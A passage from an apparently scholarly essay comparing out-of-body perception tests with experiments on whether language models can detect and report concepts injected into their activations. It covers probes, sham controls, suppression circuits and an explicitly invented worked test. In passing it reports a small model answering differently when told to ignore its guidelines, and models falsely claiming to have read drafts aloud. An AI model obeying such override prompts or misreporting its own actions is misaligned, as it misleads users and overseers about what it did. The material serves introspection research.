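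Weiler and colleagues suggest treating experimenter effects as opportunities, because an experimenter's attitude might have a psychic influence on the results. If so, a sceptic's failure to replicate a finding would be uninformative, even though sceptics' replications would be the most convincing.

Wiseman (2010) complains in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that parapsychologists routinely blame failed replications on procedures that did not suit psychic abilities. Baptista and Derakhshani (2014), in *Beyond the Coin Toss*, reject the criticism, partly by comparing the reproducibility of psychic experiments with that of experiments in related fields. Their comparison can help show whether parapsychology is unusually unreliable, but it can't show that an unsuitable procedure caused a particular failure.

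### Moving the search outside the laboratory

Weiler and colleagues also want researchers to use spontaneous cases more, provided that investigators record when each report was made, have independent people verify it, and rule out ordinary ways of learning the facts. They note that courts accept eyewitness testimony about events nobody can repeat. However, a witness in court usually describes something that everyone agrees can happen, such as a man running from a shop. Testimony needs to be much stronger when the dispute is about whether such events happen at all.

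The bigger difficulty is that spontaneous cases are rarely counted as failures. If someone dreams of a fire at a friend's house and there is no fire, nobody is likely to investigate. Recording the time of every report would help if people had to submit their reports before checking them and researchers counted them all.

### When a better prompt rescues a model

Research on AI models faces the same problem, since a model that fails an introspection test might have passed if asked a different question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found an example in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then switched the injection off. They then asked the model whether it had detected an injected concept and measured the probability that it would answer yes.

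With a plain explanation of the experiment, the probability of a yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how information from earlier activations remains available later in a conversation. It also included the abstract of Lindsey's study, which says that some models can notice injected concepts. The probability of a yes after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose to only 0.8%.

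The claim depends on the second figure. A document saying that models can introspect might just make a model more likely to say yes, which would produce the same apparent improvement if only the injection trials were considered.

Results with another document in the same study show that this danger is real. After reading that document, a poetic text about attention, the model had a 47% chance of saying yes when nothing had been injected, and an injection made a yes less likely.

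This way of explaining a failed test has limits. Control questions in the same study showed that an injection can also push the model towards yes when it is unsure of an answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried 24 combinations of wording and document, and the best score among many prompts tends to overstate how well that prompt works. They measured accuracy by averaging the share of injections the model detected and the share of sham trials it correctly called empty. The explanatory document gave 70%, but the highest score, 84%, came from a passage of meaningless filler followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model might answer that question by identifying which topic is easiest to talk about, without detecting any change in itself.

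The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, which means that the model said yes more often when there was no injection. So nobody can assume that a model that failed the test only needed the explanation that helped Qwen. As with injection strengths, a prompt picked from many needs to be tested again on other concepts.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

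In August 2026 Ferrara reported a study of eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. The study altered the models' activations in various ways on ordinary test questions and asked the models whether their computation had changed. Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model's answers reliably distinguished real changes from sham trials.

Ferrara scored the answers with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher "something changed" score than a randomly chosen sham trial, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the largest set of trials, 11,216 pairs from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.5007.

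Finding no significant difference is not enough to show that there is none. Suppose someone gets 12 out of 20 right when guessing would give 10. The result is not significant, but the person's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. The researcher sets a margin, δ, and tests two claims, that the true effect is at least δ above chance and that it is at least δ below. If the data reject both, the effect must be smaller than the margin. Ferrara worked out the smallest margin that the data would support:

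δ = (AUROC − 0.5) + z × standard error

For a test at the 5% level, z is 1.645. The observed advantage was about 0.07 percentage points and the standard error about 0.024, so δ is 0.07 + 1.645 × 0.024, or about 0.11 percentage points. At a much stricter level, p < 0.0001, δ is 0.15 points, which is still too small an advantage for a useful monitoring system.

The same reasoning applies to psychic research when there are enough trials. The Transparent Psi Project's result rules out a true success rate above roughly 50.3%, under the conditions it tested.

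Ferrara's bound comes from many measurements but only two models, and the comparison across all eight models used only 508 pairs. The bound also depends on excluding answers that the software could not read. When Ferrara counted those answers as non-detections, the pooled d′ moved from 0.004 to −0.122. Neither method gives evidence of detection, but the change is far larger than the tiny effect the test was designed to measure.

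Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence also carried a signal that its yes-or-no answers did not show. On every readable trial, the model said that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 on sham trials. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the highest of eight such estimates, so the result needs repeating, but it shows that a test can fail because the researcher looked at the wrong part of the answer.

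### Positive controls and probes

A positive control is a subject known to have the ability, included to show that the test can detect it. Ferrara made one by training a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, then tested it on 100 patterns that were not in its training data. The copy detected all 100 and raised no false alarms in 100 sham trials. With 100 trials of each kind, its true miss and false-alarm rates are probably both below 3%.

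This shows that the procedure can register a success. But the control had learned to recognise one particular kind of alteration, so an untrained model might not detect equally subtle changes.

Ferrara also trained probes on the activations of the two main models. On new examples, the probes distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes at later layers classified all 48 test examples correctly. Information about the alteration was therefore still present at a point where the model could in principle have used it.

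A positive control and a probe can together narrow down why a test failed. Distinguishing an unreported state from a suppressed report also requires removing whatever might be suppressing the report.

| Explanation for the failure | Positive control | Probe | Removing the suspected obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is blunt | Fails | May find the state | Does not help |
| The state is absent | Passes | Finds nothing | Does not help |
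| The state is present but unreported | Passes | Finds the state | Does not help |
| Something suppresses the report | Passes | Finds the state | Reports become accurate, with few false alarms |

The table makes the cases look neater than they are. A simple probe can miss a state that the activations represent in a complicated way, or find traces that the model never uses. If removing one obstacle does not help, another may remain.

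Pearson-Vogel's results best match the last row. When the researchers read each of the model's 64 layers as if it were the last, the probability of a yes after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 in some conditions, then fell sharply just before the output. In its actual answers, the model detected injections much more often when given the explanatory document, with few additional false alarms. Other researchers have since found circuits that suppress such reports.

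### A "pain" vector that models do not name

Ferrara's August study altered activations in ways that had no obvious name. A model might do better with a state it already represents and that affects its behavior. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported such a state in open-weight models, a vector that separates descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) added this vector while models read a neutral task and wrote an answer. The models then chose one of five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. The controls included sham trials, random vectors that disrupted the output as much, and a text-only condition in which the model reread its own altered answer with the vector switched off.

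The pain vector clearly changed behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it never deleted the photographs on sham trials. With the pain vector it deleted them 80% of the time, compared with 29% for a sadness vector and 23% for a random one.

But the same model did not name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials. Among the smaller models, the highest rate was 4 out of 120 trials, from Llama-3.1-8B at the strongest setting, and it named pain in 3 of the same 120 when it had only the text. Yet a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the report began.

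Ferrara then left the vector switched on during the question and the answer. At about the strength used in the original research, no model named pain more than 1.9% of the time. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports. In the control, the same altered Llama judged the mood of a neutral passage by someone else and named pain 38.3% of the time, so the vector was affecting what Llama wrote about emotion in general.

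"Pain" may be the wrong word for this vector, but a poor label can't explain most of the failures. At the original strength, Qwen2.5-32B always answered that nothing had changed, and Llama did so 94% of the time. The doubt about the label comes from an early check in which the vector made Llama call itself guilty or worthless. None of the 160 sentences in that check mentioned physical pain, so "sadness" might have been a reasonable answer.

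Training may also have taught the models to deny having feelings. Ferrara tested this with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained not to deny having them. Under one wording, it now reported a pattern with "no emotional character" in at least 90% of trials, including sham trials, and still never named pain. This counts against one form of suppression, though other forms are possible. Ferrara's prompts also did not explain how a model might detect an earlier state, and such an explanation had helped Pearson-Vogel's closely related Qwen model.

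The positive control again succeeded. After training, the models named injected pain, sadness and fear correctly in every test with new tasks, even though the text was identical in all conditions. But Ferrara also trained Qwen2.5-7B on six states and tested it on five others. With the wording used in training, it named the new states correctly at most 6% of the time and always called sadness "pain". With different wording, it named anger correctly 51% of the time, but sadness, calm and music less than 20% of the time. Training may have created narrow links between particular vectors and particular words, rather than enabling the model to use links that already existed.

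With the fear vector still on, fear appeared in 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's reports about itself but in only 8% of its judgements of the neutral passage. So the test can detect some states in models that nobody has trained to report them, which makes the failure with pain more informative.

### A failure at one setting

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, also from November 2026, partly agrees with Ferrara. It tested whether a probe and the model itself could each identify which of nine sentences the researchers had altered. Early in the training of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected by chance. By the end of the model's main training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

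The early result shows the same gap Ferrara found between available and reported information. The later result shows that ordinary training can close that gap, at least for this question, without anyone teaching the model to report alterations.

The choice of layer also affected the result. The finished model's accuracy was 89.6% when the researchers altered layer 0 but 37.7% when they altered layer 6, so testing only layer 6 would have badly underestimated the model. Ferrara's eight-model comparison used only layer 16, though further tests on three of the models covered six depths and also found nothing.

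The result may also depend on the question. Ferrara asked models which layer had changed, and in 967 of 1,184 trials they replied that they could not name one. A sentence number is much easier to give, because the sentences are in the text the model is given. Ferrara's results are good evidence that these models rarely answer the questions he posed, but not that they would fail at every question about an alteration.

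### What out-of-body researchers can separate

Researchers have no proper positive control for out-of-body perception, because nobody is known to have the ability. They can still check part of the test, for example by showing volunteers the target for a few seconds, letting them rest for an hour, and scoring their descriptions in the usual way. If the scoring could not identify the right picture even then, a failure by someone who claimed to have seen it while out of their body would mean very little. If it could, the scoring would be sound, but the researchers still wouldn't know whether the conditions suited a psychic ability.

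Researchers can partly check whether the experience occurred. Weiler, Casseb and Acunzo (2025) describe using eye movements to mark the moment it begins. A signal given at the time is better evidence than a memory reported an hour later, but it still comes from the participant and shows only that they felt out of their body.

No probe can detect a distant perception in someone's brain, because nobody knows what it would look like there. The nearest substitute would be to show participants the target picture among decoys and measure whether their skin conductance rises more for the target. The person running the test must not know which picture is the target. A reliable difference would suggest that participants had information they could not describe, but finding no difference would not show whether they lacked the information or their skin did not react to it.

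Out-of-body researchers cannot yet tell whether an ability is absent or is present but unreported or suppressed, but they can say how large an ability their results rule out. If eight people describe a target and none of the descriptions fits it best, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%. After 300 such failures, it would be no more than about 1%. Supporters could still argue that the conditions were wrong, but they would have to say which condition to change and what success rate to expect then.

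## Where the comparison fails

A person who reports leaving their body and a language model that reports an injected thought can take very similar tests. But if both named a randomly drawn target far more often than chance, under equally good controls, it would be reasonable to accept the model's result much sooner than the person's.

### A known path and an unknown one

A model's activations produce its words, so a physical path from one to the other certainly exists. Nobody knows of any path by which a number on a high shelf could reach someone asleep below it. Bayes' rule shows how much this should affect the verdict:

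odds after the test = odds before the test × P(success if the ability is real) / P(success if it is not)

Suppose a success is certain if the ability is real and has a 1 in 100 chance if it is not. A success then multiplies the odds that the ability is real by 100. Someone who gave the ability a 1 in 10 chance before the test should give it about 92% afterward. Someone who gave it one in a million should give it about 1 in 10,000.

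People disagree about the right starting odds for distant perception, and anyone who trusts the earlier positive results will start well above one in a million. But the last term in the formula has to cover leakage as well as luck. Miss Z had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of guessing her number. If there was even a 1 in 50 chance that she got it by standing up or seeing a reflection, her success multiplies the odds of distant perception by 50 at most. Filming her would have raised that limit by making such leakage easier to detect, which a longer number could not do.

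With a model, it is hard to tell how the injected information reached the answer. An injection could make the model more likely to say yes, trigger a general response to anything unusual, or make the model more likely to say the injected word. The model might also say yes only because that leads up to the word.

Lindsey's changed prompt let the model discuss any concept without claiming a detection, which counts against this last explanation. An exchange of comments on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* led to a stricter test, in which the researcher says the injected thoughts will be about one topic and then injects another, so that saying yes would be a poor way to bring up the injected word.

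### No body and no single place

Most research on self-location does not apply to a model that only processes text. The model has no inner ear, no limbs, and no eyes whose position could differ from a body's. The computer running it has a location, but moving the computer would not change the model's calculations.

| What researchers study in people | Nearest counterpart in a text-only model |
|---|---|
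| Balance and movement | None |
| The point a person sees from | None |
| The position of a limb | Which part of the network handled a word |
| Where a touch occurred | Which word or layer someone altered |
| Which body feels like one's own | Which words the model wrote itself |

Geiping defends the comparison with people's sense of limb position. Receptors in human muscles, called muscle spindles, register a muscle's length and how fast it is stretching. People learn to interpret these signals partly by looking at their limbs, and an experimenter can fool the receptors by vibrating a tendon. A language model has no such receptors, and only special training like Geiping's checks its statements against its internal states. Robots are a closer match to people, because many have sensors in their joints.

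The counterparts in the table are still only loosely similar. A model that correctly reports that someone altered the sixth word has identified an item in a list, which doesn't imply that the model is located at that word. Metzinger's account of out-of-body experiences depends on a person feeling that they are in one place and not another. A test in which a model names a word or a layer can't show that it has any similar feeling.

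Finding the altered place may also be easy, because an alteration leaves traces even in an untrained network. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports that traces of strong alterations spread to later text without any question to prompt them. After 256 more tokens, a probe could still identify the altered sentence 21.5% of the time, compared with about 11% when nothing had been altered.

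A model also has no single place because many copies can run at once. Each has the same weights but its own conversation and activations, so a researcher has to specify which run a report is about. Copying also complicates privileged access, because an exact copy with the same information would know as much as the original. Geiping therefore suggests limiting the outside observer's information or computing power.

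Being able to copy a model does make one control much better. A researcher can run the same model twice on the same text, with an injection in only one run, whereas a sleep researcher can't repeat a sleeper's night and change only the number on the shelf.

### Following an injection through the model

Ferrara points out that a researcher studying a person cannot set a specific internal representation and then ask about it. The electrodes in the out-of-body studies disturbed a region of the brain but could not write a chosen word into it. With a model, researchers can inject such a representation, trace what it changes, and switch off parts of the path.

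*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did this with Gemma3-27B. The researchers used a separately trained approximation to break each layer's calculations into many small components, and found two groups that mattered:

- **Evidence carriers** respond to the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each with a small effect. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is "granite", while others respond to things like interjections.
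- **Gates** push the model towards answering no. They are most active when nothing has been injected, and the evidence carriers reduce their activity.

The model therefore answers no by default, and an injection can make it less inclined to do so. When the researchers left the injection in place but reset the gates to their uninjected values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Most of the information about the concept survived the reset. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a concept, the model named the right one 57.7% of the time without the reset and 46.2% with it.

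The researchers also copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one. The model then falsely reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Changing a few components was enough to produce these reports, much as electrically stimulating a particular part of the brain can make someone feel that they are near the ceiling.

Two results count against the idea that an injection simply pushes the model towards yes. Switching off the 200 components that most strongly promoted a yes made no meaningful difference. The researchers also took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions. If detection depended on a push along a single line, at most one of the two opposite injections could work, but both worked for 23.3% of the pairs.

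A direction in the activations that is associated with refusing requests was also holding reports back. Removing it raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The gates still worked in the altered model, so they are not just part of its learned tendency to refuse.

### Whether to report, and where

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar division of labour in three smaller models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers worried that the approximation used for Gemma might not match the model's real calculations, so they studied attention heads, which are parts of the model itself that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

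Each model saw ten labelled words. The researchers altered the activations at one word or at none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They read the answer from the first token, so they didn't have to grade free-form descriptions.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered word correctly named | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| "None" when nothing was altered | 89% | 63% | 88% |

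These averages cover six ways of labelling the words, so some bad failures don't show up in them. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama identified a word as altered on 26 of 30 trials in which nothing had been altered.

In each model, 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model named any word, and one or two "router heads" helped select which one. To separate these roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' word only 3% to 5% of the time. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still carried the injection's location.

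The study argues that this supports a "functional metacognitive interpretation", because the model processes information about its internal state and controls whether to express it. It also reports that random vectors of the same length almost never led a model to the right word, and concludes that the mechanism responds both to the presence of an injection and to what was injected.

That conclusion is too strong. The researchers chose from each model's vocabulary the 300 concepts it located best, but they did not select the random vectors this way. They also matched the vectors by length, but vectors of equal length may not disrupt a model equally. And at least one model is good at locating meaningless changes. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, OLMo 3 located 89.6% of alterations when half of them were random vectors, so even if it located every concept, it must have located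 at least 79% of the random vectors.

### A representation or only a reaction

Both studies provide good evidence that reports of injections are grounded, because the reports changed when the researchers changed parts of the path. It is less clear whether the models represent their own states. Singh and colleagues explain the distinction with an example from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

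The mechanisms found so far could be of either kind. A burglar alarm with an off switch has one part that detects a disturbance and another that controls whether the alarm sounds, but it represents nothing about itself. The better evidence for something richer is that the size of the change explained little. Concepts that models located well changed the signals reaching the gate heads only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as concepts they located badly, but the gate heads read those changes 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. This rules out an alarm that responds only to the size of a change, but not a more selective one.

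A useful next experiment would test whether the prompts that tell a model it is obsessed with a topic affect the same gates. If they do, the gates probably respond to anything odd. If the gates respond only to injections, the case for a specific monitor would be stronger, although *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* acknowledges that even the difference between simulated and genuine introspection is hard to define.

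### Names for internal states

People who look at a number on a shelf can agree on what it is, but a pattern in a model's activations has no agreed meaning, only the name researchers give it. The "pain" vector that Ferrara tested might stand for pain as a topic, harm to the model, or a tendency to write in a certain way.

The self-blame the vector produced does not settle what the vector should be called. At the original strength, more than half of the self-blaming replies contained the self-blaming words only in a list of options, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy". The researchers who discovered the vector had reported that it responds to harm aimed at the model and not to a user's suffering. Ferrara's measurements support this in some early and middle layers but contradict it in late ones, so the best name may depend on which layer is measured.

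A probe doesn't remove this uncertainty. Ferrara's probe could tell pain from sadness, but it would have done just as well if the vectors had been called X and Y. Geiping argues more generally that a probe is an interpretation, fitted to labels that someone chose, whereas which expert handled a word is a fact the machine can record. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on how AI models work internally.

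If a model answers "shame" when the researcher has injected a vector labelled "pain", either the model or the label may be wrong, which makes the test harder to score. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing targets that need little interpretation, such as the position of a word. Otherwise, they should fix the acceptable answers in advance, using evidence of what the vector does and not just the texts it came from.

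Asking a model to rate its state can also shift that state, as shown in work by Martorell and Bianchi that Ferrara cites. A fair test therefore needs a recording of the state before the question and another at the moment of the report.

### Training can supply the report

People who report out-of-body experiences have often read about them, so a familiar description is weak evidence in their case, as it is for AI models. But nobody can learn the number hidden on a shelf from that reading. Training, by contrast, can give a model ready-made statements about itself and can also build the ability that a test is meant to detect.

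Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced one such statement through the text used to train two families of small models. The phrase "as an AI language model" almost never appears in general text, but it is very common in the conversations and rated answers that developers use to turn a model into an assistant.

| Training text | Occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| The Pile (general text) | 0 |
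| Dolma (general text) | 0.28 |
| Example conversations | 2,664 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 4,907 |

Šekrst then put several requests to the finished version of OLMo 2 1B, 25 times each. The model said no 23 times when asked whether it was conscious, but yes 19 times when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times, with walks by a river and birdsong. The models tested had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. But the people who rate the answers of any model trained this way can't see its internal states, so their ratings can't teach it to deny consciousness only when the denial is true, and its trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation would be.

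Training can also make a model pass a hidden-target test. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding a single trained vector to one layer of Gemma3-27B raised detection of injected concepts that were not in the training by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. The paper suggests that the vector mostly amplified an ability the model already had. In other cases, training may create a new, narrow ability. Ferrara cites a study in which models trained to detect injections could detect new concepts only when the new vectors were close to the ones used in training.

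A model that passes after being trained for the test is good enough for someone who wants a working detector. But finding out what models can do without such training requires testing a version that hasn't had it, too. Ordinary training can still affect that version's results. Before OLMo-3.1-32B was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, it reported injections more often on sham trials than on real ones. Afterwards, it reported them about 10 percentage points more often on real trials than on sham ones. The effect did not require pairs on any particular subject.

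Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the test. Lindsey's prompt and 50 target words have been public since 2025, so a model could have learned the expected style of answer and the word list. This would not reveal which trials had an injection, and sham trials would expose a model that reported injections regardless. The list could improve guesses at the concept, though. A model that detected half the injections and then picked a listed word at random would name the concept correctly in 1% of injection trials, far more often than if it guessed from the whole dictionary. Researchers can avoid this by drawing new words for each study.

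### Reports and experience

None of these tests measures whether anything is felt. In the Brazilian trial, eight people felt they were out of their bodies but failed to identify the picture. Their failure is no reason to doubt that they had the experience. Even a complete lack of response does not show that a person feels nothing. Comșa (2026) notes in *AI and Consciousness* that some patients who appear unresponsive have brain activity that indicates awareness.

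A correct report from a model confirms an internal state but does not show whether that state involves any experience. Comșa, of Google DeepMind, argues that what models say about themselves is not reliable evidence for or against consciousness. Models sometimes take their imitation of people too far, for example by claiming to have read a draft aloud to check its flow.

Šekrst sets out three conditions that a model's report must meet before anyone uses it as evidence about the model's inner states:

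1. The answer stays the same when someone rephrases the question, even if the new wording assumes the opposite answer.
2. The word "I" refers to the model itself in all those versions.
3. Either training did not install the statement as a default, or the report demonstrably depends on an internal state that researchers can identify without relying on such reports.

The last part of the third condition excludes some experiments that look persuasive. For example, researchers have built a "consciousness" vector from the difference between answers that claim consciousness and answers that deny it. Adding the vector makes a model claim consciousness more often, but this shows only that the vector encodes a tendency to make the claim.

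Šekrst accepts Lindsey's injected-thoughts test as a real, though unreliable, example of a report that depends on an independently identified state. It is doubtful that such reports meet the first condition. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, several wordings gave similar results, but the model reported detecting injected thoughts that weren't there when the researchers presented the same exchange as a story or as a conversation between "Alice" and "Bob".

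In a 2023 proposal, Ethan Perez and Robert Long gave self-reports a larger role. As Geiping summarises it, they accepted that models' reports about themselves are unreliable, but thought that training models on questions with checkable answers might make them more reliable on questions nobody can check. This is reasonable, since people also give more weight to a witness who has been right before.

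The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on one kind of self-report improves others. Training GPT-4o to report preferences that researchers had instilled also improved its reports of other preferences, but Geiping's training on expert routing did not help with other kinds of self-report. In both cases, researchers could also check the new answers. Nobody can check a model's reports of pain this way, so success on checkable questions could support those reports only indirectly, and only if there were reason to think the model produced both kinds of report in the same way.

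Other research gives some support to models' claims of experience. Šekrst describes work by Berg and colleagues (2025), who suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play and found that models then claimed to have experiences much more often. Berg and colleagues suggest that the usual denials may be the role-play. Šekrst replies that a model could reproduce human descriptions of experience without representing them as a performance, in which case those features would not activate when the model makes a false claim. The experiment is a good reason to distrust the denials but a weaker reason to believe the claims, because the suppressed features are not the experiences the models reported.

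## A worked test from target to verdict

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can detect and name a planted concept. The test below combines most of the controls such a study needs. Its data are invented, so they are not evidence about any real model.

### The plan

The researcher publishes this plan before running any trials:

1. Choose twenty concepts, such as "ocean" and "bread", that played no part in selecting the layer and injection strength. Inject each one 20 times, in a random order, so that every concept is equally likely on any injected trial.
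2. Mix these 400 trials with 400 sham trials and 400 trials with impact-matched random perturbations.
3. On every trial, have the model write three sentences about a train journey. Leave the injection on while it writes and switch it off before the question.
4. Ask whether anyone planted a concept and, if so, which of the twenty it was. Shuffle the list each time.
5. Show the three sentences, but not the answer, to a text-only observer and ask it the same questions about the writer. If the model said yes, the observer has to pick a concept.
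6. Let a program compare the chosen concept with the record. Count an unreadable answer as a no, and report how many there were.
7. Stop after 1,200 trials, and analyse nothing before then.

The list of concepts makes scoring simple, but the test can't show whether the model could name a concept without being offered it. Switching off the injection matters because, as Ferrara points out, an active injection can change how a model reads the question.

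The plan should also say how closely the random perturbations must match the injections. Ferrara's perturbation for Mistral-7B turned out to be about 40% more disruptive than the real alteration.

A test needs a rule for scoring unreadable answers, because altering a model can make them more common. In one set of Ferrara's trials, 11.1% of answers were unreadable on sham trials and 14.4% after an alteration. Leaving them out removes a larger share of the altered trials than of the sham trials, but counting them as "no" can also mislead. One very small model failed to answer so often that counting those failures as "no" was enough to give it a d′ of 0.83. Reporting the result both ways is safest. In the invented test, every answer is readable.

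### Detection

| Trials | Yes | No | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injected | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Sham | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| Impact-matched random perturbation | 140 | 260 | 35% |

Comparing the injected trials with the sham trials gives

d′ = z(40%) − z(5%) = −0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.39

This is a clear difference. If the researcher had run only these two kinds of trial, it would be tempting to report that the model detects planted concepts. But comparing the injected trials with the random perturbations gives

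d′ = z(40%) − z(35%) = −0.253 − (−0.385) ≈ 0.13

The model answers yes almost as often when the change to its activations has no meaning as when it represents a planted concept. Its answers therefore indicate that its activations were disturbed, but there is little sign that it distinguishes a planted concept from any other disturbance.

The test doesn't show that the two rates are equal. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the second d′ runs from about −0.05 to 0.31, and the true difference in yes answers could be anywhere from 2 percentage points in the wrong direction to 12 in the right one. A smaller test would have given a much wider interval. In Ferrara's simulation, based on variation between real test questions, the expected interval was 1.2 units wide with 32 questions and still 0.46 wide with 256.

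The model might also have detected the disturbance by reading its own three sentences. Suppose the observer says yes on 60 of the injected trials and 20 of the sham trials. The observer's d′ is then 0.61, so the text contains some evidence of the disturbance, but not enough to account for the model's d′ of 1.39.

### Naming the concept

The model answers yes on 160 injected trials and names the right concept on 60 of them. If its choices were unrelated to the targets, it would get about 160 / 20 = 8 right, and would essentially never get 60.

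This is weaker evidence that the model knew what had been planted than it looks, because the observer also names the right concept on 50 of those 60 trials. It may have picked up on clues, such as the train journey passing a harbour when the concept was "ocean". The model may still have used its activations every time, but the test can't show that it did.

The other ten trials don't by themselves show privileged access, because the observer and the model will sometimes differ just because each guesses separately. The researcher also has to count the trials that only the observer got right. Suppose there are four. Exactly one of the two was then right on 14 trials, and the model was right on ten of those. If they were equally good, the model would be right on at least ten of the 14 about 9% of the time. This result is too weak to support a claim that the model had information that the text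 didn't reveal.

### If four concepts supply all the successes

The 60 correct names could be about three for each of the 20 concepts, or 15 for each of four concepts and none for the other 16. Both results give a success rate of 15% over the 400 injections, but the second is much weaker support for a claim about concepts in general.

Treating all 400 injections as independent gives a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 18.5%. This is too narrow because repeated injections of the same word are not independent. If "ocean" has worked 14 times, a fifteenth success is to be expected. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values that models express, recommends averaging the repeated answers to each item and treating the averages as the data. Here that gives twenty averages, four of 75% and sixteen of zero, and the interval widens to about 0.6% to 29%.

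*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much repetition inflates the uncertainty:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials per concept and ρ is how strongly results for the same concept are correlated. With ρ at about 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.7 = 14.3, so the 400 injections are about as informative as 400 / 14.3 ≈ 28 independent ones. With the same correlation, injecting 100 concepts four times each would be about as informative as 129 independent injections. More concepts would also help because, according to *GYROval*, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time can give them 8% to 12% of the time when there are only 11 to 20 groups.

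The number of correct names expected by luck can also change when successes are concentrated in a few concepts. If yes answers were spread evenly over the concepts, even a model that always answered "ocean" would average eight correct names. But suppose the tested model says yes to all 80 injections of the four successful concepts and to 80 injections of other concepts, and gives only those four names, 40 times each. Reshuffling the targets among these 160 trials would then give 20 correct names on average. Sixty correct names is still far more than luck would produce, so the evidence about those four concepts remains strong.

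Something similar happened in a real study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Their Qwen model identified "programming" 99.7% of the time when it was the target, and "truth" 95.6% of the time, but had little or no success with "cats", "bread" and "death". It also chose "programming" 43.0% of the time, on average, when they had injected something else. It identified "love" only 38.9% of the time, but chose it 8.1 times as often when it was the target as when it was not, so an answer of "love" was better evidence about the target than an answer of "programming".

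### What each result would justify

The last column gives a published result that resembles each pattern, though none of these studies used exactly this design.

| Result | Strongest conclusion | Similar published result |
|---|---|---|
| No detection: yes is no more common than on sham trials | If a positive control passed, any ability is too small for this test to find. Otherwise, the test may be at fault | Eight open-weight models in Ferrara's first study |
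| Detection only: yes is more common than on sham trials, but names are at chance | The model's answers register a disturbance | Qwen3-VL-8B, which detected many injections but named few (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) |
| Names are above chance but no better than the text-only observer's | The concept affected the text; privileged access is unproven | Models estimating their own temperature setting |
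| Names are better than the observer's | Information about the concept reached the answer by a route outside the visible text | Gemma-3-27B naming concepts while shown a grey picture (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) |
| Names are better than the observer's and change when only the state changes | The report is grounded | Three models whose answers followed the position of an injection (*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*) |

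When results are mixed, Ferrara recommends making only the lowest claim whose conditions are fully met. For the invented test, the claim would be that the model often detects a disturbance and that the concept sometimes affects what it writes. Even the last row would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, who also want evidence that the model represents its own states as states.

To reach the last row, the researcher needs a second experiment in which the model reads the same three sentences in every run, with "ocean" injected in one run and "bread" in another. An observer then can't tell from the text which word was injected. In 200 such runs, guessing from the list would give ten correct names on average, and 20 or more in fewer than one experiment in 300. The researcher should again check that the successes come from many concepts. Some runs should also ask only for whichever listed word comes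 to mind first, because the injection may simply make the model more likely to say the injected word.

Swapping a model's internal states has already changed its answers to questions about other subjects. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes an experiment in which Anthropic replaced Claude's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and its answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. This shows that Claude used the pattern to answer, but a test of self-report would have to ask Claude which animal it had in mind.

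### How published procedures compare

Many self-reports concern states that nobody planted, so researchers have proposed broader ways to validate them. Barez and colleagues recommend four:

- Change the state that the model says it used, and see whether its output changes as the report implies.
- Compare the report with what other methods find inside the model.
- Rephrase the question and repeat it, to see whether the report stays the same.
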